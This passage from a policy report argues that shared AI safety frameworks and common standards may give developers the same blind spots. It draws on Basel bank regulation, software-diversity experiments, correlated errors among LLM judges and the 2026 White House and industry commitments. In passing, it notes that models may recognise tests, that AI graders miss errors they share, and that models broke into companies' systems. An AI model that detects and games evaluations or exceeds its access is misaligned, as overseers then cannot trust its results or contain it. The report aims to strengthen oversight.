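The weights also made every bank depend on the rating agencies' judgement. Mortgages were fairly safe when the Basel Committee, the group of central bankers and supervisors that wrote the accords, chose its first weights in the 1980s. By the mid-2000s, many of the pools contained subprime mortgages, loans to people with poor credit. The agencies gave the top tranches of these pools the same grades as before, so banks did not need extra capital to hold them.

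### Safer banks in a riskier system

A bank that spreads its money over several assets is less likely to fail, but if every bank spreads its money in the same way, they become more likely to fail together. Accurate risk weights would not have removed this deeper problem, which Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) studied with a mathematical model in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*.

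Two banks and two assets are enough to show this. Suppose a bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its money in a year. Each asset has a 90% chance of losing nothing, an 8% chance of losing 12% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 25%, and the two assets' losses are independent. (These figures are invented.)

If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, a loss of either size will make it fail. Each bank then has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If both banks put half their money into each asset, a 12% loss on one asset costs them only 6%, and they survive. They fail if either asset loses 25%, or if both lose 12%. The chance of that is 4.6%, so each bank is less than half as likely to fail as before. But the banks now own the same assets, so whenever one fails, the other does too.

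| What the banks hold | Each bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Both hold half and half | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| One holds 70/30, the other 30/70 | 2.8% | 4.6% | 1% |

The result depends on how likely moderate and severe losses are. Let *m* be the chance that an asset has the moderate loss and *s* the chance that it has the severe one. If the banks switch from holding one asset each to splitting their money evenly between both, each bank becomes safer when *s* is smaller than *m*, but a joint failure becomes more likely when *s* is above zero. The dilemma therefore arises when 0 < *s* < *m*. In that range, a mixed bank can absorb most losses, but occasionally one asset falls so far that even a bank with only half its money in it fails. Mixing would have no drawback if there were no severe losses, and would make each bank less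 safe if severe losses were more common than moderate ones.

With these numbers, a regulator should prefer specialised banks to identical mixed ones only if a joint failure does more than five times the damage of a single one. That is possible, because a joint failure leaves no surviving bank to take over the customers.

Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could avoid this choice by encouraging banks to diversify differently from one another. In the last row of the table, each bank holds 70% in a different asset and 30% in the other. Each can survive a severe loss on its smaller holding, so a single bad asset never causes both to fail. Real losses come in more than two sizes, and the benefit would rarely be so clear. In Beale and colleagues' model, the expected cost of multiple failures depended largely on the banks' exposure to risk and how much they differed. They think a regulator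 who rewarded difference might get a more stable system and need less extra capital. Romano thinks asking large banks to diversify less would be politically difficult, because a policy that makes individual banks more likely to fail would be hard to justify to the public.

### The argument that Basel spread one mistake

Romano argues that common rules like Basel's give banks everywhere a reason to follow the same strategy, so an error in the rules affects the whole system. When American house prices fell and more subprime borrowers defaulted, short-term lenders could not tell which banks held the bad securities and stopped lending. Banks had to sell assets quickly to raise cash, which pushed prices down. Accounting rules then required other banks to record the lower prices even if they had sold nothing. Banks also used similar risk models, so many sold at the same time.

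In January 2007, commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of dollar-funded programmes that issued short-term debt to buy assets such as these securities. Non-American banks sponsored $412 billion of that total. Romano thinks the crisis might have stayed largely within the United States if the rules had been more varied.

Friedman and Kraus, in *The Worst Regulation in History*, mostly blame the Recourse Rule. They say that American banks ended up with proportionally three times as many mortgage securities as other investors, whom the rule did not cover. They don't think the regulators were foolish, because local housing slumps had ruined banks before and a security backed by mortgages from many regions seemed a sensible protection. They object that any rule strong enough to work will "homogenize the behavior" of the banks under it, so a regulator's mistake can spread to every bank instead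 of losing one investor his own money.

### Same rules, different holdings

The capital saving does not seem to have been enough to make banks buy these securities in large amounts, because most banks held few of them. *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2012) uses regulatory filings to estimate what 231 American banking groups held at the end of 2006. The typical group had only 0.15% of its assets in highly rated tranches, while fourteen groups with large trading businesses averaged nearly 5%. Holdings differed even among the three largest groups. Including off-balance-sheet vehicles, Citigroup had an estimated 10.7% of its assets in these tranches, Bank of America 5.1% and JPMorgan Chase 4.3%.

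Erel and colleagues therefore rejected the simple version of the argument, that a shared capital saving pushes all banks the same way. Holdings were highest at banks that created such securities. These banks had unsold stock, knew the product, and perhaps wanted to show buyers that they trusted it. They might also have gained the most from the capital saving, so the rules may still have had a subtler effect. The study found only correlations and did not cover foreign banks, which matter a great deal to Romano's argument.

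Miller (2017) found in *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* that after the rule changed in late 2001, groups that had at least $50 billion in assets and created such securities increased their holdings, on average. Smaller groups' holdings changed little. Miller later obtained the letters that banks had sent to regulators about the draft rule. According to the Mercatus Center's *The Recourse Rule and Its Role in the Last Crisis*, the share of these securities in the portfolios of groups whose subsidiaries had sent letters rose from about 1% to about 7% by early 2007, while the other groups stayed at about 1%. The banks that sent letters were probably those that expected to gain most from the rule, so this doesn't prove that the rule caused the purchases, but it suggests that some banks responded to the rule and most ignored it.

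These findings weaken Friedman and Kraus's claim more than they weaken the worry about joint failure. The rule did not make American banks alike in general, but three banks held about half of all the highly rated tranches in the sample and about half of the banking assets. A system can be in danger when a few very large members make the same bet, whatever the typical member does. The danger was also hard to recognise before the crisis, because banks with more of these securities looked no riskier on the usual measures once Erel and colleagues controlled for differences such as size. During the crisis, the shares of the fifth of banks with the largest holdings did about 14 percentage points worse than those of the fifth with the smallest.

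*Appreciating diversity*, an article on regulation, lists several reasons that banks also have to imitate each other without a common rule. For instance, a government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together, and no single bank has a reason to consider the risk that its similarity to other banks creates for the system. Romano accepts that banks would have herded anyway, but argues that Basel gave them an obvious point to converge on.

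Basel also set minimums, so any country could have required more capital, and American regulators could have raised the charge on subprime securities. Romano notes that politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes, which made restricting mortgage lending unwelcome. Harmonisation therefore explains only part of the failure to correct the risk weights.

### Why countries wanted a common minimum

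Before 1988, each country set its own capital requirements, and countries with lower requirements gave their banks an advantage over foreign competitors. The Basel Committee says it aimed to halt the "erosion of capital standards" and remove this source of unfair competition. AI developers face a similar pressure when their frameworks let them relax safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. Separate capital rules would probably have varied for a while and then weakened everywhere, so they would not have provided the kind of diversity Romano wants.

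The common minimum did not end this competition. A 2013 Bank of England speech concluded from the average risk weights of 17 large international banks from 1993 to 2011 that the race to the bottom may have continued through lower risk weights. The second accord had let the largest banks calculate risk with their own models, subject to approval, so a bank whose model rated its assets as safer could meet the same 8% minimum with less capital than its competitors. California's SB 53 similarly lets AI developers set their own thresholds.

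Some common rules don't steer banks towards the same assets. Romano's example is a plain leverage ratio, which requires the same capital for every dollar of assets. It doesn't make one asset cheaper to hold than another, so it gives banks no reason to crowd into the same one. But a bank that needs as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan may prefer the risky loan.

A common rule can also spread to places where it fits badly. Beck, Jones and Knaack (2019) found in *Mind the gap* that many developing countries were adopting Basel standards unchanged, partly out of concern for their reputation, although a small group of mostly rich countries had written the standards. This is close to DiMaggio and Powell's account of organisations that copy others to gain legitimacy.

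### What Basel changed after the crisis

The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the securitisation framework* (2014) acknowledged that the old rules had relied mechanically on outside ratings. According to the law firm Cadwalader's *Revisions to the Securitisation Framework*, the old rules also set risk weights for highly rated tranches much too low and created "cliff effects", in which a small drop in a rating caused a large jump in required capital. The revised rules were due to take effect in January 2018, about ten years after the crisis began. The Joint Commission changed its four-hour antibiotic rule within about a year of the first clear evidence of harm, but unlike the Basel Committee, it did not need more than two dozen jurisdictions to agree.

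The third accord also added a leverage ratio, extra capital requirements for the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and a limit on how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement. According to the Bundesbank, the committee spent years balancing rules that track risk closely against rules that are simple and comparable. The accord still kept risk weights, including the lower weight for mortgages. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, complained that the accord ignored how similar large banks had become.

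Friedman and Kraus believe the mistake had already happened again. European rules required no capital against government bonds, so banks bought large amounts of them after 2008, and doubts about whether governments could repay then threatened the same banks. Cetorelli and Kundu (2026), in *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm*, describe how American bank groups have continued to adapt to the rules since the third accord by moving capital between their closely regulated banks and their lightly regulated affiliates. Davies (2025) reported that every member of the Basel Committee, including the American ones, had backed full and consistent implementation of the common standard while the United States was visibly moving away from it.

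In an earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Romano proposed that countries could openly apply to depart from Basel. Other members would review each plan and withdraw permission if monitoring showed that it increased risk to the system. Regulators could then compare results across countries. They can sometimes run experiments within their own country, too. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed a restriction on short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall, for a randomly chosen group of stocks. The harm that company managers had predicted did not appear, and the commission changed the rule.

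### How far the comparison with AI goes

The rating on a mortgage security determined how much protection the rules required, as an evaluation of an AI model does. Ratings that had worked for ordinary mortgages stopped working when the product changed, much as AISI's judgement about internet access became outdated when models improved. Romano cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a law tied costly safeguards to one evaluation, every developer would have the same reason to build models that scored just below the threshold. Giving developers different evaluations would at least make it harder for all of them to exploit the same weakness.

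Other parts of the comparison fail. A forced sale by one bank reduced the value of what other banks owned, including banks that had been careful. AI developers share suppliers and are open to the same attacks, but they have no market that passes on losses in this way, so one developer's safeguards don't get weaker when a competitor's fail. Safety frameworks also don't reward developers for building one kind of model, as Basel's weights in effect rewarded banks for holding one kind of asset. And bank regulators worry most about many failures at once, whereas with AI a single failure may be enough for disaster. In that case, the two identical banks in the table would be the better arrangement, because their chance of at least one failure is 4.6%, against 19% for the specialised ones.

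## Experiments on separate work and on copying

The earlier calculations assumed that developers who wrote their frameworks separately would miss dangers independently. Software engineers once made the same assumption about errors in separately written programs, and two of them tested it. Their experiment suggests what would happen if developers stopped reading each other's frameworks. Other studies examine whether copying slows the search for better solutions in groups whose members can see each other's solutions.

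### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the programs and uses the answer that most of them give. If the programs fail independently, a few fairly reliable ones make a very reliable system.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for the same task. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, by checking 15 conditions, many of them geometric. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a trusted program.

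The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which will be 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

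Different mistakes could also make programs fail together. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson write that many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Similarly, two safety frameworks could miss the same danger if one left it off its list of risks and the other tested for it too weakly.

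Separate work still helped. A single program failed on about 700 of the million tests on average, while a group of three that voted failed on about 40. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, a group of three would have failed about once if failures had been independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

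### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested the method properly. They objected that the programs were small, that the students had written them alone as a class project, and that 200 tests were too few. Avizienis thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

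Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of tests on average, far less often than the programs in the critics' experiments that had reported a failure rate. They found no evidence that the critics' best-known later study had tested for independence. Its specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for theirs, and prescribed algorithms that the programmers would otherwise have had to choose. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, also found that failures were not independent.

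Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but the later evidence supports them on the main point. The criticism that they used students and one small problem is fair, and they had said themselves that their result might not apply to other programs. The argument about the long specification also matters for safety frameworks, because developers who all start from a detailed template may produce very similar frameworks even if they never see each other's drafts.

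In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI instead of students. They gave the original specification to coding agents built on 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of those programs then failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

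The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if one angle of the triangle is greater than 90 degrees. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same tests. Changing the model and the language evidently did not produce different enough ways of solving the problem. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

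### Why independent authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this should happen. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so programs will tend to fail on the same ones even if their programmers never communicate.

Let θ(x) be the proportion of authors whose programs would fail on input x. If we choose two authors independently, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ(x)². The chance that a single program fails on a random input is the average of θ(x), which we can call p. The chance that two programs both fail is the average of θ(x)², and by the definition of variance:

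chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ(x)

The first term is the value we would expect if failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies across inputs and is never negative, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose four-fifths of the dangers in AI models are easy to notice, and each developer has a 2.5% chance of missing each one. The other fifth are hard to notice, and each developer has a 40% chance of missing each one. The average chance of a miss is 10%, as in the report's first example, but the chance now varies between dangers, with a variance of 0.0225. The chance that two developers both miss a danger is therefore 0.01 + 0.0225, or 3.25%, instead of 1%. If one developer has missed a danger, the chance that another has missed it too rises from 10% to 32.5%, because the danger is probably a hard one.

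| Five developers, each missing 10% of dangers on average | At least one misses | All five miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frameworks, all dangers equally hard | 41% | 0.001% |
| Separate frameworks, some dangers harder | 28% | 0.2% |
| One common framework | 10% | 10% |

Separately written frameworks would therefore share many of their gaps, but far fewer than identical ones. In this example, uneven difficulty makes it about 200 times more likely that all five miss a danger, and adopting one framework makes it about 50 times more likely again. (The inputs are invented, but the direction of the effect is not.)

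The formula also shows that consensus is least reliable on problems that most people get wrong. If each developer has a 70% chance of missing a particular danger, there is a 78% chance that most of a group of three will miss it. This is a reason for caution about California's reference to "industry-consensus best practices".

Knight and Leveson ran all their programs on the same tests, whereas AI developers have different models. A danger that one developer is likely to miss may not yet exist in another's model, which makes simultaneous misses less likely. But different developers' models can gain a dangerous ability at about the same time. By the summer of 2026, models from four developers had proved able to break into real companies' systems, so those developers faced much the same containment problem.

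### Making the differences deliberate

Simply telling authors to work apart leaves the differences between them to chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if they have to use different methods. If θA(x) and θB(x) are the chances that authors using methods A and B fail on input x, then:

chance that both fail = pA × pB + covariance of θA(x) and θB(x)

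The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two then do better than they would if they failed independently.

To continue the example, suppose that half of the hard dangers involve practical help in a laboratory and half involve advice to experts. Method A, a written test, misses 75% of the first kind and 5% of the second. Method B, a laboratory trial with novices, misses 5% of the first kind and 75% of the second. Each method still misses 10% of all dangers. If two developers both use written tests, they will both miss a danger 5.7% of the time. If they use different methods, they will both miss it 0.8% of the time, which is lower than the 1% for independent developers.

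Using different methods helps when one developer catching the danger is enough to protect everyone. It makes things worse when a single miss is enough to cause disaster, because the chance that at least one developer misses the danger rises from 14.3% to 19.2%. Each developer could avoid this trade-off by running both tests itself.

Knowing which methods differ in the right way is also hard. Littlewood and colleagues report that the one experiment with a negative correlation was rather contrived. A second method may also be so much less reliable that using the better one twice would be safer. Airbus used deliberately different software in some aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that separate teams would have to restrict their communication with system engineers, which was an important protection against mistakes in the requirements. Developers who stopped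 talking to each other to keep their frameworks different would similarly lose warnings such as the one that led Anthropic to check its test environments.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to grade or monitor other models, so a mistake that several models share can undermine several frameworks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they chose at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

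Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. On one dataset, the models were right about 92% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with an average error correlation of r, the researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as:

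n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

These three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 ÷ 2.12). On a second dataset, about safety, accuracy was only 71% and the three models were again equivalent to about 1.4.

A developer that uses a competitor's model as a second grader may therefore get a much less independent check than it expects. In the same study, models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. The mistakes of weaker open-weight models, which anyone can download, overlapped less. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But variety did not always improve accuracy. On the first dataset, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of eleven.

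Some of the apparent agreement on errors may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because accurate models that gave the same correct answer would all be marked wrong. This would affect the best models most, since they make few real errors. Still, the studies together show that it is risky to treat agreement among models as confirmation.

Even if one model is right, the others may outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Similarly, one developer's warning could fail to protect the others if they treat their agreement with each other as evidence against it. They would need to check the warning itself, for example by repeating the test that produced it.

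### Copying and the search for better methods

Another possible advantage of separate work is that people who do not copy each other may keep looking for longer. David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied this with a computer simulation in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). They gave 100 simulated agents the same complex problem and varied which agents could see each other's solutions. If an agent saw a better solution than its own, it copied the best one in view. Otherwise it tried a small change to its own solution and kept the change if it helped.

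When every agent could see every other, the group improved quickly and then settled on one fairly good solution. When the agents stood in a line and could see only their neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, but the group kept a variety of approaches for longer and finished with a better result.

The reason is that small changes do not always lead to the best solution. Suppose a developer can make its tests light or thorough, and can run them often or rarely. Light, frequent tests score 6 out of 10, and thorough, rare ones score 8. Light, rare tests score only 3, and thorough, frequent ones score 4 because staff cannot keep up and start cutting corners. A developer with light, frequent tests will get a worse result if it changes either feature alone, so it stays at 6. If every developer copies that combination before anyone has tried thorough, rare tests, nobody will reach 8. (The scores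 are invented.)

In experiments with people, by contrast, groups did better in networks where information travelled quickly. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people play an online game in which they searched a map for oil. Players could see where some of the others had drilled and how much they had earned. Mason and Watts ran 256 of these experiments with different networks. The map had one main peak and many smaller ones, so the earlier theory predicted that slow communication would work better.

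Mason and Watts attributed this to the players' decisions about when to copy and when to explore. Lazer and Friedman's agents always copied a better solution if they saw one, but people can keep exploring. Each player in the experiment also saw only three others, even in the fastest network, whereas each agent in the fully connected simulation saw 99. And the game was short, so a slow group had less time to benefit from its greater variety.

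A later simulation by Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic, *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), suggests that how people copy also matters. Well-connected groups did better than poorly connected ones when agents copied the most common solution they saw, but worse when agents copied the most successful one.

Fast copying is therefore most useful when small improvements lead reliably to the best solution, when time is short, or when people keep experimenting after they copy. Slow copying is more useful when a group can get stuck on a good solution and has time to find a better one. Fast copying suits a basic rule, such as checking that an offline test is really offline, but slow copying suits the choice of tests for loss of control, because nobody knows whether today's best methods can be improved step by step into good ones.

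Two features of these studies make copying look more useful than it may be for AI developers. First, the players and agents could see how well each solution scored. Developers seldom learn whose safeguards work, so they may copy the best-known companies. SaferAI, however, found some of the best practices at other companies.

Second, everyone in a group worked on the same problem, whereas developers evaluate different models. An evaluation that works well on one developer's model may work badly on another's, perhaps because the second model is better at recognising that it is in a test. A developer that copies a method therefore still has to test it on its own model. Those tests could also restore some variety, since different models may need different changes to the method. A developer that copies only the text will not find out whether the method works on its model, and will not add any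 variety.

### Why separate governments may experiment badly

Leaving organisations to choose their own rules does not guarantee useful experiments. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), Steven Callander and Bård Harstad built a mathematical model of districts that can try out policies. A trial costs money, but every district can learn from the results, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A district can discourage this by choosing a policy of little use to its neighbours, so that they have to run their own trials.

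Suppose a trial costs a state $4 million and has a 50% chance of finding a policy worth $10 million to it. Its neighbour is already trying a policy with the same chance of success, which would be worth $9 million to the first state. If the first state waits, it can expect to gain $4.5 million. If it also runs its own trial, it has a second chance of success, but after paying for the trial it can expect only $3.25 million. It will therefore wait. It would run its own trial only if the neighbour's policy were worth less than $4 million to it, which gives the neighbour a reason to choose such a policy. (These figures are invented too.)

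Callander and Harstad found that districts left to themselves choose policies that are too different, and so learn less from each other. They would learn most if their policies were more similar, because each could then use the others' results. This complicates the case for local experimentation, because a success with one policy may be little evidence about a very different one.

Callander and Harstad's remedy is for a central government to impose a common policy only after the districts have run their trials. Each district then wants its own policy to become the common one, so it has a stronger reason to experiment and to choose a policy that others could accept. Harmonising too early would remove that competition. The remedy also depends on knowing which policy worked, which is easier for an unemployment programme than for a safeguard against a rare catastrophe.

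The model is theoretical, and AI developers' motives differ somewhat from those of its districts. A developer may want competitors to copy its safety tests, because a disaster at any company could harm all of them. But good evaluations are expensive, and a developer that can use a competitor's results has less reason to pay for its own. The incentive to rely on competitors' results is strongest when the companies' AI models are alike. If the models are very different, each developer has to run its own tests but learns less from everyone else's.

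## The common AI standards planned in 2026 and ways to keep variety

Callander and Harstad recommended running separate trials first and adopting a common policy only once the trials had shown what worked. In late 2026, AI developers and the White House began to agree on common standards without waiting for such trials. They have mostly settled who should check a developer's safeguards but have said little about how to check them, so there is still time to keep some variety in the tests.

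### What six companies signed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page voluntary agreement. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each developer should have:

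- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Most of the frameworks in SaferAI's study scored zero for internal audit, so this would close a gap that copying can fix.

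The companies also agreed to keep their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. METR's nine common elements included no such rule. The companies adopted this one ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so a common text can evidently spread a lesson quickly. The other risks Mascellino lists are the familiar cyber, biological and chemical ones, and they do not include manipulation.

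The agreement had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The audits themselves have no deadline. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so there could be six different sets. (The December list names SpaceX, xAI's parent company.)

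Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody has announced a penalty for breaking it. The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could do more to make developers alike than the two-page text, because the companies can use them to agree on particular tests and suppliers. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the developers were "moving together as one". LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several of them signed another common text in December, the Dumfries House Principles, which a British non-profit drafted.

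### A standards body that is still mostly a plan

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US brokers. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an American organisation should test the most powerful systems before release. He thought the industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power.

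Most of the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the body's provisional name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn developers' earlier promises into concrete practices, and certify auditors.

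| Question | Joint Commitment | Planned standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed | OpenAI has confirmed the work, but most details come from unnamed sources |
| Who writes the standards | Each company for its own controls, while all six discuss best practices | The new body, which three developers are designing |
| Who tests against them | An outside auditor that each company hires | Undecided |
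| Who takes part | Six companies | Undecided, but probably not Meta or many open-model developers at first |
| Penalties | None announced | None announced |

The working group has not decided whether the new body should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests some frontier models, but some members of the group doubt that CAISI has enough resources. If the new body wrote the standard, designed the test and ran it, a flaw in the test could affect every member of that body. Even if testing twice seems wasteful, a separate CAISI test of the same model might catch the flaw.

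The comparison with FINRA also leaves out that FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine brokers or expel them. The three developers first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

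The reported candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Few people have their expertise, so some overlap in roles is hard to avoid. But METR has already compared the frameworks, written a template for them and taken on reviews of the 2026 incidents. If its founder also helped to write the standards, one organisation's assumptions could affect the frameworks, the standards and the incident reviews.

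### Who should write the rules

Supporters of common standards want outsiders to be able to compare developers and want developers to stop assessing their own work. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the Joint Commitment for the second reason but sees a large gap in it, because it does not define who may audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. A firm could also help design a developer's controls and then assess them. SaferAI disclosed a similar conflict over G42's framework. The gap is real, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from strict qualifications.

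In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, although it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

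Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them. Cohere has an obvious interest, since its framework got the lowest score in SaferAI's study and a strict standard could be expensive for it. But SaferAI found that companies outside the leading five had the best version of about a quarter of the practices it examined, and a body designed only by the leaders could easily miss those versions.

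Bodies that set climate standards for companies face the same problem. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about these bodies, recommends that no single interest group dominate and that industry have no part in choosing the non-industry representatives. Under these principles, the three developers should not choose the outside members of their new body.

### California's alternative

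California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods and then gives public bodies a way to check the results. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. California therefore asks developers for evidence that it can use to write better rules later. This sequence is close to the one Callander and Harstad recommend.

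California's approach will work only if the state can learn from the results. Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort the information it receives about incidents. The level of detail matters most for shared blind spots. Nobody can compare vague frameworks, but if California issues a detailed form, every developer may overlook whatever the form omits. California could instead ask every developer for the same facts about its results, such as how often a safeguard failed, and let each choose its own tests.

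The checking is also unfinished, and the Carnegie report calls for a stronger system of evaluation, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that could fully automate AI research. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves illustrate how quickly ideas can spread between the people who write rules, those who enforce them and those who must follow them, though they don't show that the report was biased.

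### A common minimum with different tests above it

Several designs could keep the benefits of sharing without making every developer depend on one source. Nobody has tested any of them in a controlled trial with AI developers, and only fast incident sharing has a clear success.

The simplest is to make everyone meet a common minimum and then require each developer to add a different test of its own. The minimum would catch basic mistakes by careless developers, while the extra tests could catch dangers that the common one misses. The extra tests do not have to be very good. Suppose the common test misses 10% of dangers and each additional test misses half of what is left, independently of the others. (The figures are invented.)

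| What each of five developers uses | At least one misses a danger | All five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The common test | 10% | 10% |
| The common test and a second common test | 5% | 5% |
| The common test and a different test of its own | 9.7% | 0.3% |

Even where one failure is enough for disaster, different tests are safer than a second common test if developers that catch a danger warn the rest and those warnings succeed more than half the time. Without warnings, a second common test looks better. The required success rate is easier to achieve than the 76% in the earlier example, where the developers had no common minimum.

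Every developer would have to run a second test, and some would probably choose the cheapest one that counted. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives some support for adding the test, because groups of three separately written programs failed far less often than single programs. But under the Basel Accords, American regulators did not go beyond the minimum for subprime securities, so a standards body would have to require the second test rather than hope that developers add one.

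### A second auditor and a search beyond the list

Using more than one auditor or test supplier could reveal a fault that one firm repeats for all its clients, as Irregular did in 2026. But each extra firm needs access to unreleased models, which creates another way for secrets to leak. Each also adds cost, and Desai warns that smaller developers may not be able to afford even one expensive audit. Having a second firm repeat a sample of the first one's tests would be cheaper.

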